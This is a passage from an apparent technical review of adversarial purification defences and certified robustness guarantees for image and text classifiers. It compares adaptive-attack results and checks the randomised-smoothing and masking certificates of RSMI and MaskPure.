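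*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) found two faults in the earlier tests. The software computed some gradients wrongly, and most papers judged an attack by purifying the finished image once, although another purification might have given a different label. With both faults corrected, accuracy under attack fell below 17.19%. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the protection, but an attack that spread its changes smoothly across neighbouring pixels defeated that version too.

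The two groups disagree about why purification fails. Chen and colleagues observed that an attack could not make the diffusion model produce an image of a different class, and concluded that part of the attacker's change survives purification and fools the classifier. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with correct gradients steers the diffusion model itself, so that its output no longer follows the distribution of clean images. If they are right, a denoiser protects the classifier but also gives the attacker a second trained network to exploit. The adaptive attack on RMLM did much the same with text.

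Researchers also disagree about how much of DiffPure's protection depends on randomness. When Lucas and colleagues made it use the same noise every time, it kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between three noise patterns restored accuracy to 88%. They concluded that most of the protection comes from the denoising. Liu and Wei's later test suggests that most of it comes from randomness, because most of the protection disappeared once the random numbers were fixed. Lucas and colleagues' tests predate the corrected gradients, so both of their accuracy figures may be too high.

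Recent work finds the same problem in defences that don't use diffusion models. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested simple ways to clean images of web-shop pages before an AI agent processes them. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the differences are too large to be chance.

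Text denoisers may not lose as much robustness as image purifiers do. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but has to replace whole words in a text, and the need to preserve meaning rules out many replacements. However, text denoisers have been tested almost entirely with standard attacks in black-box settings, and such tests would not have revealed any of these weaknesses in image purifiers.

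### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal guarantee is a proof that no change to the text within a stated limit can alter the label. It applies to every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on the testers' skill.

Moon and colleagues base RSMI's guarantee on randomised smoothing. Smoothing turns a classifier F into a new classifier G, which averages F's output over random noise added to the input u:

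G(u) = average of F(u + δ), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Let p_a be G's probability for its top label and p_b its probability for the second. The top label then can't change as long as the input moves by less than the radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below that point. With p_a = 0.9, p_b = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the radius is 0.15 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.38.

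The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.38. If the attacker moves the input less than that distance straight towards the boundary, more than half of the copies still fall on the correct side. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of copies on the correct side, but it also lowers that share, which shrinks the radius.

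RSMI adds its noise to the outputs of several layers, and Moon and colleagues extend the theorem to that case. But their published formula can't be right. It divides by the first layer's σ where the formula above multiplies by it, so a classifier with almost no noise would have an almost unlimited radius. The theorem also covers only the noise. RSMI masks words too, and altering the text can change which words it masks.

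The radius is a distance in embedding space, measured over the word vectors of the whole text. An attacker changes words, and a single swap may move a word's vector further than the radius. If a swap moved the vector by 1 (an invented figure), the text would be well outside the radius of 0.38, and two such swaps would move the text by about 1.4. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacked text is not guaranteed to stay within the radius, so they rely on experiments to show that RSMI works.

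MaskPure's guarantee, which Gietz and Kalita adapt from the earlier defence RanMASK, limits the number of changed words instead. Let p_c(x) be the chance that a randomly masked and refilled copy of the text x gets the label c. If the text has j tokens, the defence leaves k of them visible, and an attacker changes d of them to produce x′, then

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ β·Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k)

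C(j, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from j, and Δ is the chance that at least one changed token stays visible. As in SelfDenoise's guarantee, copies that hide every changed token get the same label whether they come from the clean or the changed text, so only the other copies can get a different label. β is the chance that a copy of the clean text gets the label c when at least one of the tokens the attacker changes is visible. The label is safe if p_c(x) − βΔ is more than 0.5.

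Suppose a 40-word news item has 60% of its words masked, which leaves 16 visible, and p_c(x) is 0.98. Gietz and Kalita set β roughly equal to p_c(x). If one word is changed, Δ is 0.40 and p_c(x) − βΔ is 0.98 − 0.39 = 0.59, so the label is safe. If two words are changed, Δ is 0.65 and p_c(x) − βΔ falls to 0.35, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Gietz and Kalita report that the median AG News text is safe against one changed word at masking rates of 10% to 50%, and against two at 60% and 70%. These figures don't fit their formula. With β equal to p_c(x), the label is safe only if p_c(x)·(1 − Δ) is more than 0.5. At a masking rate of 30%, 1 − Δ is about 0.3 for one changed word, so no text could meet this condition. No text could meet it at 60% with two changed words either.

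The 2021 benchmark lets an attacker change about 13 words in an average news item, and even the published figures fall far short of that. RanMASK, which masks words without refilling the gaps, reaches a median of five words, but only by masking 90% of the text.

A guarantee also needs many more copies than ordinary use does. Gietz and Kalita estimate a lower limit for p_c(x) that holds with 95% confidence. If all 11 of MaskPure's usual copies agreed, that limit would be only 0.76, too low to guarantee the label against one changed word even at 60% masking. Kassis and colleagues similarly criticise guarantees for image purifiers, which can need thousands of samples per image and cover only small changes.

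Neither guarantee ensures that the meaning stays the same. Changing "not" to "now" turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", but a guarantee against one changed word would force the classifier to label both sentences unfavourable. A faithful paraphrase that replaces ten words would have no protection, although its label should stay the same. Embedding distance has the same weakness, because sentences with opposite meanings can be closer together than paraphrases.

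Both guarantees also concern only the label, so neither rules out semantic drift that leaves the label unchanged.
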